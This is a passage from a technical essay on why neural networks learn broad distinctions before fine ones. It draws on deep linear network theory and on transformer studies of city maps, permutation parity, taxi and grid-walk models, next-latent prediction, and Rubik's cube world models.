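Networks can learn broad distinctions before fine ones even when both affect the current output. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived this for deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of weight matrices ($y = W_2 W_1 x$ for two matrices). The singular value decomposition splits the relation between inputs and outputs in the training data into independent patterns, each with a strength $s$. A pattern that separates large groups of items usually has a larger $s$ than one that separates two similar items.

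Let $a$ be how much of a pattern the network has learned so far. If training starts from small weights and the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, $a$ follows

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a),$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. Learning is slow at first because $a$ is small, then speeds up, and levels off as $a$ approaches $s$. Starting from $a_0$, the pattern reaches half its final strength at

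$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right).$$

With four corners in two groups of two, the network must output, for each corner, a feature of size 1 for its group and a feature of size ½ for the corner itself. The group patterns then have strength 1.5, and the patterns that separate corners within a group have strength 0.5. If $a_0 = 0.001$, the network half-learns the groups at about $2.4\tau$ and the individual corners at about $6.2\tau$.

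A network with a single weight matrix instead follows $\tau\, da/dt = s - a$. Starting from near zero, both kinds of pattern reach half strength at $0.69\tau$, so the stages come from depth as well as from the data. Saxe and colleagues also found that if a deep linear network solves its task optimally with the smallest possible weights, items that produce similar outputs have similar internal representations. Affordance packing in the taxi model closely resembles this.

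The four-corner example is only an analogy for the taxi model, which is nonlinear and has to work out the intersection from a list of moves. Each corner in the example also has its own output feature, whereas intersections with the same exits have the same correct prediction for the taxi's current move. Both differences would tend to make the taxi model learn position even later.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, observed a similar progression in a transformer. He gave each of 5,075 real cities an arbitrary number and trained models to answer geometric questions about them. In a model trained on questions about angles, nearby cities first clustered together in the activations while the loss barely fell. The clusters then spread out into a map as the loss dropped. A linear probe for the coordinates improved slightly earlier than the answers did.

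Park's model grouped cities by location, while the taxi model groups intersections mainly by legal moves. In both cases the early groups contain items that need similar outputs, since nearby cities give similar angles. Park also found that the map was largely fixed after about the first 15% of training, although the loss kept falling. The taxi model's nearest-neighbour angle was 45.5° at the same point in its run, close to its final 46.4°. But its position edits became much more reliable after that, so the model's use of the map was still changing.

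### A shortcut that some models skip

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied a task in which a model reads a list of rearrangements of three or five objects and has to give the order of the objects after each one. An obvious coarse feature of this task is *parity*, which is whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps. Three objects have six possible orders, three of each parity, so knowing the parity reduces the uncertainty about the order from 2.58 bits to 1.58.

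Some of their models learned in two phases. They first got the parity right across the full training length of 100 rearrangements, and only then learned the exact order. In other models, parity and exact order improved together. Even runs that differed only in the order of the training data could follow different patterns. The models that improved on both together tended to learn faster and work better on longer sequences.

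A model may not learn a useful coarse feature first, even when the feature is easy to compute. A second taxi run might likewise show the legal-move groups and exact position improving together. The network's design and starting weights also affected whether it learned parity first. About half of the GPT-2 models did. Pythia models, another family of language models, usually learned parity first when trained from scratch, but usually didn't when they had already been trained on text.

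A model can keep track of parity without knowing anything else about the order of the objects, because it only has to count the rearrangements with odd parity. It can't work out the next legal-move set from the current one in the same way, because corners with the same exits, such as P and Q, can lead to corners with different ones. It therefore has to learn something about position to keep track of legal-move sets, which may be why position readings were already improving while the taxi model formed its groups.

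### How the rides and the objective change the rewards

On shortest-path rides, knowing the direction of the goal is more useful for predicting moves, and knowing every legal move is less useful. Suppose that a taxi at P is heading for a goal to the north. If it takes the shortest route, it will nearly always go north, so knowing the goal's direction can reduce the loss on that move by close to 1 bit. Learning that east is also legal improves the prediction little, because the taxi almost never goes that way. This would explain why the models trained on shortest paths can track the direction of the goal but have a poor map of the streets.

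The model trained on noisy shortest paths is fairly comparable to the large random-walk model, since both have 48 layers and the same width. It trained on more tokens in total, about 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion, but its own-group share was only 41.1%, against 91.4% for the random-walk model, and its position code was far weaker. More training on the same kind of ride therefore seems unlikely to close the gap. But the type of ride may not explain the whole difference, because the noisy-path model made five passes over a smaller set of rides, while the random-walk model made one pass over a larger set.

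Baumgartner and colleagues found a related contrast between a model trained on random walks and models trained to write shortest paths. The random-walk model built up a representation of its position that no longer depended on the earlier direction tokens. When they erased those tokens' activations from layer 8 onwards, the model still completed loops of 4 to 12 moves every time, but erasing them in the early layers brought its success close to zero. The shortest-path models depended on the direction tokens through all 12 layers. Again, the type of path was not the only difference, because the shortest-path models were scored only on the path they wrote, not on the walk that revealed the grid.

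The questions a model is trained on can also change the shape of its internal map. Park trained separate models on different relations between the same cities, including distance, angle and compass direction. The cities formed threads, sheets or scattered clusters in the models' representations, depending on the question. Park could still decode the cities' coordinates from most of these models. Models trained on two or three kinds of question each had much more similar maps, even when they had no kind of question in common.

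A transformer may also learn position beyond what the next prediction requires. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports on small transformers trained on random walks on a square grid, where each walk had to end at a set place after 20 moves. In one version, the researchers placed obstacles so that three positions had the same probabilities for the next move. The models still represented them differently.

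Position is cheap to compute on this grid. The first attention layer gives roughly equal weight to all the moves so far and averages a direction code for each of them. If $\Delta_i$ is the displacement of move $i$, the result after $t$ moves is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \Delta_i = \frac{\text{position relative to the start}}{t}.$$

Together with a code for $t$, this gives the position. The method works because a move east covers the same distance everywhere on the grid. In Manhattan, street lengths vary, so this sum gives a rough location but not the exact intersection. The grid models were studied only after training, so the results don't show when they learned position. But they suggest models could learn exact position much earlier in a regular town than in Manhattan.

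### Making position pay sooner

With ordinary next-token training, a transformer at P or Q may not need to represent which corner it is at. At the next move it can look back through the earlier tokens and work out the position then. Teoh and colleagues designed next-latent prediction to remove this option. As well as the next token, the model has to help a small second network predict its own next internal state from the current state and the next token. The training loss becomes

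$$L = L_{\text{token}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{state}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{KL}},$$

where $L_{\text{state}}$ penalises errors in the predicted state, and $L_{\text{KL}}$ penalises the predicted state for giving different next-token probabilities from the true one.

Teoh and colleagues proved that if a model predicts both tokens and states perfectly, its state $h_t$ must be a *belief state*, meaning that it contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future:

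$$P(\text{future} \mid h_t) = P(\text{future} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t).$$

If one can predict the next token from the current state, and compute the next state from the current state and that token, one can repeat these steps to the end of the sequence without going back to the history, so the current state must contain everything needed to predict the rest of the sequence. The proof makes this argument backwards, starting from the end of the sequence.

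The model therefore has to tell P and Q apart before the taxi moves. Going north from P and Q leads to corners with different exits, which need different internal states, so a model that used the same state for P and Q couldn't predict the next state correctly. The exact position now affects the loss immediately instead of one move later.

Results from the finished models fit this reasoning. Beckmann and colleagues compared a next-latent model with a next-token model of the same shape that had trained for six passes over the same rides. The next-latent model did much better on the street probe and got more legal-move sets exactly right (99.0% against 96.9%). On rides between distant points, a wrong intersection was most active in 0.24% of its steps, against 0.56% for the next-token model. The next-latent model's own-group share was slightly lower (84.7% against 88.2%).

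Not every measure improved. Position edits worked about equally well in both models, and the next-latent model did worse on the street steering test, which Beckmann and colleagues consider less reliable. With only one model of each kind, the smaller differences could be due to chance. A more interesting prediction is that exact position should start to catch up with legal moves earlier in training under the next-latent objective. Testing this would require saved checkpoints from both kinds of run.

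### Do early capacities help later ones?

The taxi run shows only an order, so it can't settle this. Several other studies did change what a model learned first.

Li, Guo and Andreas first trained models to predict only parity, then trained them on the full task with three objects. The models went on to use parity as part of their method for finding the exact order. Even Pythia models pretrained on text did this, though they usually skip the parity shortcut without that first stage. So a capacity that a model learns early can shape how it learns a later one, but it may not help. In this case, it led to the method that generalises worse.

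Baumgartner and colleagues saw a similar persistence in a model trained to find shortest paths from complete tours of a grid. After further training with random walks as input, the model did better on new grids but still depended on the direction tokens in every layer. This training still scored the model only on shortest paths, which may also have kept it from changing its method.

In one of Park's tasks, the model must say whether the line between two cities crosses the line between two others. Models never learned this task when trained on it alone, but they did when he paired it with any other task. He suggests that models form a map of the cities from the other tasks and then use it for the crossing task. This is plausible, but he trained the tasks together, so the result doesn't show that models had to learn the map first.

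The closest thing to a direct test uses Rubik's cubes. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) first trained transformers to predict the colour of every square after each turn in a random sequence. They then trained the same models to output the shortest solution to a scrambled cube. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at each cube and is rewarded for the ones that solve it.

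They varied the amount of state training across 41 models for each of two cube sizes, and kept the later stages the same. They then compared how accurately linear probes could read the cube's state with how much each model gained from reinforcement learning:

| Cube | Correlation, all 41 models | Correlation, without the weakest group |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2×2 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 3×3×3 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

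The second column leaves out the seven models with the least readable states. Gupta and colleagues explain that, on the smaller cube, these models were too weak for reinforcement learning to find many successes to reward, and on the larger one, they had unusually large gains because they started from such a low level. But removing them changes the results a lot, especially on the larger cube, which makes the relationship look less dependable than the second column suggests.

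In a separate comparison with five seeds per setup, models with state training solved more cubes than models trained only on solutions, whether they learned the state first or alongside the solutions. Better knowledge of the state therefore seems to help planning, but the model doesn't have to learn it first. The models with more state training also had more training in total, which may have helped them in ways the probes didn't measure. When Gupta and colleagues fixed the total amount of training data, the best results in long training came from using only about an eighth of it to teach the state.

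The cube experiment is most relevant to the later part of the taxi order, from position to completed journeys. It can't test whether knowing legal moves helps a model learn position, because every turn of a cube is legal in every state. Unlike the taxi model, the cube models also didn't discover the state on their own in the first stage, because the researchers gave them the correct colours after every turn.

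Researchers could test the grouping account in taxi models by keeping the same streets but replacing the eight directions with a thousand arbitrary labels, assigned at random to each intersection's exits. Almost no two intersections would then have the same set of legal moves. If the model still learned exact position as quickly as before, it would not have needed the grouping stage. Slower learning would be harder to interpret, because arbitrary labels would also remove the regular directions that make a compass and a rough position easy to compute.
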